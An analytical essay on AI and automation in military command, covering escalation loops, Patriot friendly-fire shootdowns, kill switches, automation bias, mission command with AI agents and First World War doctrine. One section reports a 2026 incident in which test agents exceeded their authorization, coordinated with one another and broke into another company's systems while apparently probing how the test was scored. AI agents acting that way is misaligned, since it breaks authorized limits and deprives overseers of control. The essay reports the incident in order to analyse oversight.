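A system that works well on its own can behave very differently when it meets another one. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's software set its price at 1.2706 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by

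0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

In 2011, two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs each set their price as a multiple of the other's, and the price of a biology book doubled about every three rounds, reaching $23.7 million before anyone intervened. Two countries' forces could escalate in the same way. If each side answers a provocation with one 20 percent larger, the tenth response is about six times the size of the original provocation. Diplomats might have weeks to interrupt a sequence of ten responses, but software could complete it in under a minute. If one side multiplies by 1.5 and the other by 0.6, each round is 0.9 times the size of the last and the exchange dies down. Neither government knows the other's multiplier, so tests of its own software cannot show whether an exchange will escalate or die down.

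The American research institute RAND explored this problem in a wargame, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The game was set in a near-future crisis in East Asia involving China, North Korea, and the United States and its allies. Players had crewed and uncrewed forces and could choose how much autonomy to give the machines. They adjusted this to show resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

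Giving machines more freedom can work as a threat because it makes a force harder to restrain. But the government making the threat gives up some of its ability to stop, as governments did when they mobilized in 1914. The evidence for this is thin, since RAND's study was exploratory, relied on a single wargame, and required people to decide how imaginary machines would behave. If they assumed that the machines would act fast and follow instructions literally, unintended escalation was a likely result. The game shows one way such a crisis could develop, but not how likely it is.

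### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air defense system had to protect troops against missiles that could arrive within minutes, so they let the system do much of the work automatically. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado aircraft returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery shot down the aircraft, killing both crew members.

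The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery was also still waiting for the equipment it needed to communicate with its headquarters. The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was heading for their radar, and waiting might have killed them if they had been right.

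On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that commanders had kept the launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them to fire. The system was in automatic firing mode and the standby setting was the last thing preventing a launch, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

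The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had intercepted all nine ballistic missiles they engaged. In the same campaign, Patriots wrongly shot two coalition aircraft, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A system that watches so many friendly aircraft will hit some of them unless its error rate is extremely low. The board recommended giving operators more control over a largely automatic process. Operators would also have needed new training, because their existing training had taught them to trust the software.

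### What to do when the link fails

The battery that shot down the Tornado had to act without its headquarters. Designers of automated systems have to decide in advance what should happen when contact with headquarters is lost. From the late 1950s, American nuclear bombers could fly to a set point outside Soviet territory and would turn back unless they received a coded order to continue. A bomber with a broken radio would therefore turn back. In Perimeter, however, a broken link was one of the conditions for a launch.

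The better default depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose h is the chance that leaders would have called the operation off, U is the cost of an unwanted attack and M is the cost of failing to carry out a wanted one. Stopping is better if

h · U > (1 − h) · M

If h is 5 percent, U is 1,000 and M is 20, the left side is 50 and the right side is 19, so the system should stop. If the system is defending a city and M is 500, the right side is 475, so the system should continue. The comparison favors stopping for most attacks planned in a crisis and continuing for close defense, although the Tornado case shows that defense also needs tight limits.

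If losing contact stops an attack, an enemy can easily defend itself by jamming the radio link. Ukrainian forces have responded by fitting drones with software that keeps following a target after the link fails. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that this raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The operator chooses the target beforehand and the drone reaches it within seconds, so the situation has little time to change. An agent that selects new targets after a day without contact is much more dangerous.

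The first version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, made a similar distinction in 2012. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost contact, it was not allowed to select new targets. Under the directive, designers were to expect jamming, spoofing and decoys, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time.

### Approval as a routine

Armed forces often respond to concerns about automation by requiring a person to approve each strike, but approving proposals all day can itself become a routine. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "[t]he approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She doubted that someone supervising several systems could recognize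 a wrong recommendation in time.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first choice, received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge and leveled off among those with the most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so trained officers may behave differently.

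If the pattern holds for officers, a short course on AI might make them trust it too much. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who also testified at the hearing, called for more AI education across the military and specialized training for people who work on targeting. The specialized training is probably more important.

Time pressure and uncertainty also make bad advice harder to resist. In a 2024 study, Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed people images marked as enemies or civilians, then asked them to identify one from memory and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants changed their answers in roughly two-thirds of cases in the larger of two experiments. Deferring was not foolish, since they had little other information, and a tired officer with 20 seconds per target may be in a similar position.

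Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) that they often spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants in Gaza. They said they mainly checked that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. The Israeli military disputed this account and said that analysts examined each target independently. The officers were anonymous, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement.

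More accurate software can make its remaining errors harder to spot. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in 100 did. At a 30 percent miss rate, a staff reviewing 1,000 proposals that contain ten errors would let three through. An officer who accepts everything from a tool that is right 97 percent of the time will also be right 97 percent of the time, so high approval rates do not reveal the problem. Airports test screeners by inserting false images of weapons into the X-ray display. A headquarters could also add known bad targets to the queue, provided it removed them before anyone could strike them.

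People may also stop approving individual steps. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users of Anthropic's programming agent let it work without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that they had switched from approving steps to watching for trouble. This can work well for programming, where people can usually undo a bad change, but a supervisor who interrupts a weapon system after the first bad step may be too late.

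The US military is considering the same switch. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official said that people still make every critical operational decision, which is compatible with the doctrine because it describes the future.

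### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

A supervisor who only watches has to notice problems quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills when some of them went beyond what it had authorized and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to the technical report it published in August.

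METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation the same month. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. The attack lasted three days and OpenAI took at least a week to notice it, so a faster way of sending a stop order would have made no difference.

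The incident shows that many agents can act together outside their limits without an expert developer noticing. This is relevant to the Pentagon, whose chief AI officer said in June 2026 that it was building a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting, while "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". However, the agents in the incident were experimental and were running in a hacking test, which is very different from an officer using Maven to compare targets. The incident therefore cannot be used to estimate how often military agents would exceed their orders. It is also not evidence that military agents would ignore a command to stop, because OpenAI did not know during the attack that there was anything to stop.

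### Rules that require a way to stop

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it. The duty applies only once someone notices the mistake, and a staff with no time to check may never notice it.

The January 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and must be able to see the system's status. The directive also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles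 for AI, which call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways.

These requirements apply only to weapons, and the directive also excludes cyber capabilities, mines and unarmed platforms. Planning software is therefore not covered, even if it controls most of the steps before launch. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software connecting sensors to weapons should itself count as a weapon system. The rules on stopping would then apply early enough to be useful. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors a more modest tightening of the existing terms.

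On 5 June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered the 2023 directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed annually after that. The deadline was 3 September, but Military Times was still citing the 2023 directive on 16 September. The memorandum calls for "controllable" AI, defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The definition doesn't specify how quickly someone must be able to act, so a system could meet it and still fail the halting condition. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could endanger American and allied troops if it shortened testing or weakened commanders' control.

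Congress may write some of these requirements into law. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep people in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the full Senate had not taken up its version of the bill by mid-November, and the bill will expire if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

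Compliance with existing guidance is uneven. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials in charge of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems once they were in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so this may not have been decided yet. But monitoring determines how quickly people notice a problem, and it is difficult to add to a system built without it.

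### The case for a central off switch

Software has a great advantage over an army on trains because it can stop everywhere at once. In August 1914, soldiers had to drive into Luxembourg to bring back a single company. An operator who withdraws permission from a central server could stop thousands of connected drones or agents within seconds. Stopping would also be less disruptive. A halted army corps blocks the railway and runs short of fodder, while halted software can save its state and resume an hour later. Leaders who know that a false alarm will delay them by only an hour may be willing to stop on weaker evidence, which would let them decide faster.

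This argument is strong for machines that are still connected and have not yet fired. It does not cover code that spreads by itself, or anything already in the air that cannot receive an order. A central switch mainly shortens the time needed to send and obey an order, and in the table's software column those stages together take only 0.2 minutes. Even if they took no time, the halt would still need 12 minutes and the rockets would still leave after four. The switch would help only if the force combined it with a hold before launch.

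The switch also has to be selective, because troops under fire need their air defenses to keep running when everything else stops. An enemy who gained control of the switch could disable a whole force, which is partly why Trump's memorandum says that no company or adversary may be able to disable a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The government can still keep its own switch. But if a supplier discovered a dangerous fault before the military did, it would have to find an official who could approve a shutdown, and the software would keep running in the meantime.

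A headquarters can test its arrangements for halting a sequence by introducing a serious error into an exercise without warning and timing each stage of the halt. If it warns the staff beforehand, it will learn how fast the order to halt travels, but not how long they take to realize they need to send it.

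## Mission command and centralized control with AI

Armies have long tried to make their plans less rigid by putting less detail into their orders. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation and leaves the method to subordinates. Under detailed command, headquarters also decides the method, and a unit that meets something unexpected has to ask for new instructions. AI could strengthen either approach.

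### From Prussia to current doctrine

Mission command began in the Prussian army, which reformed after Napoleon defeated it in 1806. German officers later called it *Auftragstaktik*. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* attributes mission command mainly to technology, which let nineteenth-century armies move so fast and spread so far apart that one general could no longer direct a battle himself. In 1869 the elder Moltke told his commanders to order no more than was strictly necessary and not to plan beyond what they could foresee.

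The German army ran its mobilization of 1914 to a minute-by-minute timetable, because corps that chose their own trains would have blocked each other's lines. Once the troops had unloaded, their commanders had a great deal of freedom. In early September the younger Moltke ordered Alexander von Kluck's First Army to help drive the French away from Paris, but to stay behind the neighboring Second Army and guard its flank. Kluck was already well ahead and decided that waiting would defeat the purpose of the order, so he disregarded the instruction to stay behind and crossed the Marne. The French attacked his exposed flank a few days later.

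The US Army's 2019 manual, which Pfaff still cites in *Fighting with Data* (2026), describes mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". Such an order gives the commander's intent, a task for each unit, and the few details units need to stay out of each other's way. NATO similarly speaks of centralized intent and decentralized execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* objects that this could mean very little, since even the Russian army, which it treats as the model of detailed command, leaves execution to its units. Mission command and detailed command differ in whether subordinates may choose the method.

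### What a purpose leaves open

Suppose each step fixed in an order has a 5 percent chance of no longer making sense by the time a unit reaches it. An order with 20 fixed steps then has a 64 percent chance of needing at least one change. An order with only three, such as a start time, a boundary and a bridge to leave intact, has a 14 percent chance. Under detailed command, the unit also has to wait for headquarters to hear about the problem and reply before it can make each change.

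Mission command therefore gives a force more options and lets it change plans faster, but it can also make the force harder to stop. Headquarters may not know which route a unit has taken, and officers trained to act without contact with headquarters may carry on when they lose it.

Mission command also takes years to prepare. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, list three requirements: well-trained units, leaders who share a way of thinking, and an uneven flow of information, with detailed reports going up and short statements of intent coming down. Much of this shared thinking comes from routines. A captain can improvise an attack in ten minutes because all the platoons already know the same drills.

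### The pull toward headquarters

New technology has often tempted senior officers to take decisions back from their subordinates. Van Creveld, in *Command in War* (1985), described American company commanders in Vietnam fighting on the ground while their battalion, brigade and division commanders circled overhead in helicopters, one above another. In 1996 an American officer, Robert Bateman, predicted that mission command would die "with the last non-digital company command". Mission command is still official doctrine 30 years later, though doctrine is weak evidence of what commanders do. The French army has found that some of its centralizing digital tools can discourage or even paralyze subordinates' initiative, according to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence*.

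AI strengthens the temptation to centralize control because software can combine the reports from every company into one picture, whereas a general's staff could never read them all. The most powerful models also run on large banks of servers, which armies keep well away from the front. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, gives another reason to centralize in Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap*. Missiles and cyber attacks launched from thousands of miles apart can hit one target together only if somebody at a higher level coordinates them.

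*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) gives an economic account of when AI centralizes decisions. It separates prediction, which means filling in missing information from data, from judgment, which means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. AI makes prediction easier, which makes judgment more valuable because the two are used together. If senior people can specify the judgment in advance, machines can apply it everywhere and their subordinates have little to decide. If the right choice depends on the details of each case, someone must judge each prediction as it arrives, so decisions move down to the people who know those details.

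Goldfarb and Lindsay expect war to fall mostly into the second group, because its data are unreliable and its goals are often disputed. Their argument also explains why AI has spread first in tasks such as supply, where data are plentiful and the goal is clear. They consider automation riskiest where the goal is clear but the data are poor, and give the example of a weapon that fires on civilians or friendly troops.

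Headquarters can also gain control without giving more orders. Matei and Reed want AI to condense the many reports from the field and send each unit only what it needs. In their opening example, a Ukrainian intelligence officer near Bakhmut sees a single alert about a halted armored column and requests a strike without looking at the full video feeds. He does not have to search through hours of video, and Matei and Reed cite research that too much information makes decisions worse. But an officer who sees only what the software has selected has little basis for disagreeing with it. Whoever sets the filter considerably influences what he does, even if he is formally free to choose. Small Wars Journal (2026) makes a similar argument about the private companies that build these systems.

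Wilcox and Metcalf worry that if software does most of the planning, officers may gradually lose the ability to improvise that mission command requires. Officers develop judgment by working through problems themselves, and they understand a plan better if they have to brief it and answer for it. The War College team that anchored on a machine's plan is a warning sign, but a one-day game cannot show whether a skill fades over years.

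Better evidence comes from medicine. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found that experienced doctors detected precancerous growths in about 28 percent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI aid. Afterward, they detected them in only about 22 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study was not a randomized trial, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop, and spotting a growth is much simpler than planning an attack. Still, the study suggests that even experts can lose some skill within months. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to stop using the software as soon as they notice they no longer understand the plan.

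### Planning at the front

The case for decentralizing starts with the danger to headquarters. Kott says that a command post with a hundred people, antennas and tents survives only minutes at the front in Ukraine. A handful of officers with planning software could do some of its work and move every few hours. Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) argues that headquarters have grown large enough to threaten mission command, and that AI agents could shrink them by taking over routine staff work.

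Small units also need to work when the enemy jams their communication links. Models that recognize vehicles in satellite images can now run on a portable computer. One supplier told Breaking Defense that a single soldier can carry the computer's satellite link in a backpack, while the older antenna weighed 160 pounds and took three people to carry.

A simple comparison shows how the choice depends on communications. Suppose that a plan made at headquarters is worth 100 if updates get through and 20 if they do not, while a plan made on the spot is worth 80 either way. If the link works a share p of the time, central planning is better when

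100p + 20(1 − p) > 80

Centralized control is the better choice only if the link works more than 75 percent of the time. If AI on a laptop raises the value of the local plan to 90, that threshold rises to 87.5 percent, which strengthens the case for delegating. But if the larger models at headquarters also raise the value of the central plan from 100 to 130, the threshold drops to about 64 percent. Giving small units AI will therefore not by itself decentralize an army that gives its headquarters much better AI.

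An army also has to decide which tools its units should trust. Pfaff argues that past accuracy is a poor guide for plans, because nobody can know beforehand whether a plan will work. A failed plan may still have been the best available, and a successful one may have been based on a coincidence in the data. He proposes judging how well people and software together fit their surroundings. The system should make the situation easier to understand, help people form plausible explanations, and improve as results come in.

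In Pfaff's example, software detects that enemy vehicles in a valley are too spread out for defense and too irregular for attack. Soldiers suggest that the formation may be a feint, or may be protecting something valuable such as air defenses. They then have the software look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either explanation. Pfaff considers AI particularly useful for this kind of reasoning, whereas Wilcox and Metcalf think language models are incapable of it. Their views differ less than they seem to, since in Pfaff's example the soldiers come up with the explanations and the software helps to test them.

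Pfaff's approach suggests that an army should assess the same tool separately at each level of command. Software that works well in a headquarters with a fast connection may be useless to a company that has had no new data for six hours. But fit is harder to measure than accuracy. A display can make a battle seem clear to a tired officer even when the display is wrong.

### The CSIS study of AI staffs

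The most detailed proposal for a headquarters built around AI agents comes from Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*. They argue that today's staff sections, for intelligence, operations, supply and so on, have hardly changed in 200 years and are too slow. They compared three replacements:

- In the Networked Staff, each section keeps a few people and gets its own agent. The agents pass work to one another, and people check it.
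- In the Relational Staff, several groups of agents each write a complete plan, and a person, probably the commander, chooses among them.
- In the Adaptive Staff, a small team works with a planning agent, and other agents keep revising the plan as reports arrive.

The study tested them against three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a wave of strikes on command posts and supply hubs, and a landing. Jensen and Strohmeyer call these wargames, but nobody played them as opposing sides. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini material from more than 200 texts and asked each model to assess and score the designs. Three workshops of about ten experienced officers each then discussed the output. Each design received 90 scores, with these averages:

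| Campaign | Adaptive | Relational | Networked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 4.07 | 3.60 | 3.37 |
| Strikes | 4.40 | 3.50 | 4.10 |
| Landing | 4.23 | 4.60 | 3.30 |
| Published overall average | 4.39 | 3.90 | 3.59 |

The Adaptive Staff came first overall, but the Relational Staff came first in the landing. The Adaptive Staff's published overall average looks too high, because its three campaign averages give 4.23 and the same calculation reproduces the published averages for the other two designs. The ranking stays the same with the lower figure.

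Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative", which is fair. The differences were statistically significant, but the test treats the 90 scores as independent when they came from three models that may share the same biases. A model may also score one design highly for adapting because the description it was given says that the design adapts to changing conditions. The published scores do not include the present staff, so they cannot show that any of the designs would improve on it. The Pentagon's AI office paid for the work, which CSIS published as *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose software the team used.

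Jensen and Strohmeyer say little about how much freedom units outside headquarters would have. The Relational Staff could become very centralized, because one commander could compare complete plans within minutes and send out the chosen one in full detail. They note that this commander would be an obvious target. They also see an advantage in leaving more decisions to people in the early days of a blockade, when rules are unclear and a small incident could escalate. Their example is the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders in 1962.

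### Chinese views on central control

Chinese military writing contains a wider range of views on AI and command than American writers often recognize when they assume that China will use AI to centralize. Kevin Pollpeter, who studies the Chinese armed forces at the research organization CNA, told Breaking Defense that Chinese military writings on information technology strongly favor moving authority down to the lowest levels. Several describe AI as a kind of chief of staff that would give a commander options and leave the choice to him. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND, who has read similar arguments, could not say whether China's military leaders take them seriously.

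There are good reasons to doubt that Chinese commanders would delegate much. The armed forces belong to the Communist Party, and Pollpeter thinks the political commissars who represent it in military units have gained influence under Xi Jinping. Chinese officials also criticize some officers for the "Five Incapables", which include being unable to judge a situation, understand a superior's intentions or deal with the unexpected. Mission command requires all three abilities. AI might help such officers plan for themselves, or it might give their superiors a reason to bypass them.

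The Chinese concept of systems destruction warfare aims to break the links between an enemy's headquarters and its forces. Chinese planners therefore have reason to worry about their own links. Dean Cheng, a China specialist at the US Institute of Peace, warns against assuming that an authoritarian state cannot adapt, and points to the innovations of Nazi Germany. American doctrine favors delegation, but American leaders do not always follow it. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to know how an individual captain would stop a ship. The available evidence is more about what Chinese officers write than how they command, so it cannot show which country will delegate more in a war.

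### Giving an AI agent a purpose

Mission command assumes that the subordinate is a person. If a commander tells a lieutenant to keep the enemy from using a bridge until dawn, the lieutenant will probably understand that he should not shoot at refugees crossing it, fire at enemy guns in a neutral country, or blow up the bridge if his own brigade needs it in the morning. Nobody has to write these limits down, because he has spent years learning what his army and country want.

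An AI agent given the same order has to infer the same limits. The commander could list them, but then the order becomes the kind of detailed instructions that mission command was meant to replace, and some of the rules will be wrong in a situation nobody expected. A rule against destroying the bridge, for example, would be a mistake if enemy tanks were about to cross it and cut off the brigade.

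In 2020 Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote that machines had no understanding of why their predictions mattered. That claim is harder to defend now that language models have learned from an enormous amount of writing about what people value. A current model could probably name all three limits at the bridge if someone asked. An agent pursuing a goal under pressure is less certain to act on them, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went well beyond what OpenAI had authorized. Somebody also still has to decide how much the bridge is worth compared with the refugees, which was Goldfarb and Lindsay's main point.

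Copies of one model also fail differently from people. If a thousand lieutenants receive an ambiguous order, some will misread it, others will ask what it means, and their superiors will notice the differences in what they do. A thousand agents running the same software may all misread it in the same way within a minute. Spreading agents along the front does not necessarily decentralize command either, because if one office sets their goals and limits, it has made many of the decisions in advance. INSS's *Losing the Loop* describes this as authority moving into design and authorization, and warns that responsibility may become harder to assign.

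A workable order for an agent probably combines a purpose with a few firm limits. Wiggins (2025) recommends that commanders state authorities, limitations and acceptable risk along with their intent. For an agent, these might be an area it cannot leave, a time when its permission ends, and acts that need a person's approval. INSS's *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering* argues that limits work better when designers build them into a system's goals and escalation thresholds than when reviewers add them later.

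The commander can also ask an AI agent for a backbrief, which armies already use to have a subordinate explain how he intends to carry out an order before he starts. An agent could within seconds list every action it expects to take, and the commander could correct a misunderstanding before it did any harm. This works best when the commander has time to read the list. It helps little if the agent later changes its plan, unless it has to report back before doing anything not on the list.

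### When initiative widens a war

The strongest objection to delegating, whether to people or to software, is that local initiative may replace the goals a superior assigned, a problem Wilcox and Metcalf raise. On 18 September 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army blew up a short stretch of railway near Mukden, in Manchuria, and blamed the Chinese. The army seized the city by the next day. The government in Tokyo wanted to contain the fighting, but the army kept advancing and occupied most of Manchuria within about five months, so local officers effectively chose Japan's policy toward China.

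The American strategist John Boyd compared mission command to a contract in which the superior lets the subordinate choose the method and the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's purpose. The Kwantung officers broke that contract, so their actions were not mission command as its defenders understand it. But honest officers can also widen a war by misjudging what their government would accept, and the risk grows with the number of officers free to decide. If each of 100 commanders independently has a 1 percent chance of starting a wider war by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 63 percent. A single headquarters could therefore be much more likely to make this mistake than any one commander and still be safer than all 100 together.

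AI makes this more serious if it lets a small unit plan attacks that once required a large staff. Goldfarb and Lindsay cite Marine general Charles Krulak's term "strategic corporal", meaning a junior leader whose actions can have political consequences. They think such leaders will need political judgment and enough technical skill to tell when the software is wrong.

Central control does not always prevent escalation, because a distant headquarters can order an attack that someone on the spot would know to be a mistake. Governments can partly solve this by reserving a few decisions and delegating the rest. Kennedy did this when he ordered his forces not to return fire over Cuba but let his captains handle their own ships. Crossing a border or attacking a nuclear power's forces would be obvious decisions to reserve. A company that has lost communications should be free to change its route,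 timing and targets within its own area, but should not make any of the reserved decisions, even if it misses an opportunity by waiting.

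## How armies changed their routines on the Western Front

Commanders who are free to choose their methods mostly choose among drills their units already know. By the end of 1914, many of those drills no longer worked on the Western Front, the line of trenches from the Swiss border to the English Channel. The British, French and German armies had to replace them during the war, and they lost enormous numbers of men while doing so.

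### The steps of revision

To change a routine, an army has to notice at the front that the routine is failing, get honest reports to headquarters, and work out the cause. Headquarters then writes new doctrine (official guidance on how to fight), retrains the troops, and finds equipment that suits the new method. In *The Dynamics of Doctrine*, a study of the German army, Lupfer (1981) adds that commanders have to enforce the change, check how it works in battle, and correct it.

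Soldiers can usually tell that an attack has failed, but often can't tell why. The British drew a poor lesson from their attack at Neuve-Chapelle in March 1915, concluding that they needed heavier bombardments. Before the Battle of the Somme in 1916, they fired 1.6 million shells over six days, which warned the Germans and tore up the ground the infantry had to cross.

Headquarters can also receive too many reports. Hunzeker and Harkness note in *Detecting the Need for Change* that British headquarters was handling 195,000 telegrams a month by the end of the war. They argue that armies detect failure best when a group including front-line soldiers and specialists filters the reports, can disagree safely, and gives its findings directly to senior commanders. In their account, the British set up formal arrangements of this kind in 1917.

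### Germany's defense in depth

Until the summer of 1916 the German army tried to hold its front trench whatever the losses. Falkenhayn, who had replaced Moltke as chief of the General Staff, removed some commanders who failed to retake lost trenches. On the Somme this policy crowded men into the area where Allied artillery was most effective.

Paul von Hindenburg and Ludendorff took over in late August. Ludendorff toured the front and asked for accurate information, "not a favorable report made to order". Hermann von Kuhl, an army group's chief of staff, sent his own officers to watch battles. He also invited front-line officers to headquarters, though they were reluctant to talk at first.

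German headquarters began work on a new doctrine on 8 September 1916 and issued it on 1 December. It divided the defenses into zones. A few men held an outpost zone up to a kilometer deep, with a battle zone of roughly one and a half to three kilometers behind it. Attackers who reached the battle zone were tired, out of touch with their own artillery and under fire from machine guns they had not seen. Reserves then counterattacked before the enemy could dig in. These reserves had to move within minutes, so the commander of the front battalion took charge of any reinforcements that reached his sector, even if their own commander outranked him.

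Two weeks later the French attacked at Verdun, and the German reserves were still too far back. Ludendorff removed the two generals responsible. He was more patient with reasoned criticism. Colonel Fritz von Lossberg, an expert on defense, wrote a paper arguing that the doctrine gave forward troops too much freedom to fall back, and Ludendorff had it distributed as training material. Over the winter the army set up schools for commanders and staff officers, moved to smaller divisions and gave each infantry company light machine guns.

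The German Sixth Army had again kept its reserves too far back when the British attacked near Arras on 9 April 1917, and it lost a lot of ground. Ludendorff telephoned officers at the front, decided that the doctrine was sound but the Sixth Army had applied it badly, and sent Lossberg to take over as its chief of staff. Five days later the British attacked again. In one sector their leading units lost two-thirds of their men and were back where they had started by 8 a.m.

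This took seven months, which is fast for an army of millions, but that count starts after Falkenhayn had left as chief. Joffre had warned the French against crowding the front line in January 1915, and some German staff officers favored a thinly held front that year after reading a captured French document. German headquarters recommended a second line in June 1915. Counting from then, the new doctrine took about a year and a half, and for most of that time the obstacle was Falkenhayn's opposition.

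### The attack of March 1918

The Germans prepared their new method of attack even faster. Headquarters decided on 11 November 1917 to attack in the spring and issued the doctrine in January, and the army attacked on 21 March. The Germans had already done much of the work. Since 1915 Captain Willy Rohr had been training assault troops to advance in small groups with machine guns, mortars and flamethrowers, and his battalion taught other units between its own attacks. The Germans had also captured a pamphlet by a French captain, André Laffargue, who recommended pushing deep into the enemy's position and leaving strongpoints for later waves. The French army had circulated it for information only, and the British had not translated it.

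The artillery had to learn to hit targets without firing test shots, which would have given the attack away. A Captain Pulkowsky worked out how to correct for each gun's peculiarities and the day's weather. Officers at several headquarters insisted this could not work. The army tested the method, adopted it, and had Pulkowsky teach it to about 6,000 officers and sergeants.

On 21 March the Germans bombarded the British for five hours and then took about 140 square miles in a day, with nearly 40,000 casualties. On the Somme the Allies had taken 98 square miles in 140 days, with more than half a million casualties. The Germans had fewer than 300 casualties per square mile, compared with over 5,000 for the Allies.

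These figures make the German method look better than it was. The British defended badly, and the Germans never turned the captured ground into a strategic breakthrough. The Germans could fully prepare only 56 of their 192 divisions for the attack, and their best troops suffered heavy losses that the army could not replace. Georg Wetzell, who ran operations on the Western Front, complained that too many units had still waited for permission to advance.

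### The British and the French

| Date | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 1916 | British, on the Somme | 57,470 casualties for about three square miles |
| 1 July 1916 | French, on the Somme | About 1,600 casualties; took nearly all their objectives |
| April–May 1917 | British, around Arras | About 142,000 casualties against 85,000 German; early gains, then stalemate |
| 16–25 April 1917 | French, under Nivelle | About 134,000 casualties; no breakthrough |
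| 8 August 1918 | British Fourth Army, at Amiens | About 9,000 casualties; advanced up to eight miles |

On the first day of the Somme, many British soldiers advanced in lines because their commanders thought new volunteers could not manage anything more complicated. In February 1917 the army issued a pamphlet that gave each platoon separate sections for rifles, hand grenades, rifle grenades and the Lewis light machine gun, so that one group could fire while another moved. The Western Front Association's *Tanks and Storm Troopers* argues that the British failed to see how useful the Lewis gun could be when combined with other weapons in an attack, and that their hopes for the tank may have contributed to this failure. The pamphlet shows that the army had the idea by early 1917, though units did not necessarily practice it.

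The 25 months between the first day of the Somme and Amiens overstate how long the British took to change their methods. Philpott and Boff (2019), in *Introduction*, point out that the disaster of 1 July was not typical, and that one British corps succeeded that day. The Germans were also much weaker by Amiens, in August 1918. The British had already combined massed tanks with a short, surprise bombardment at Cambrai in November 1917. Their defensive methods improved less. That winter they copied the German system of defensive zones from captured documents but did not fully adopt the counterattacks that made it work, and on 21 March the Germans took 21,000 British prisoners.

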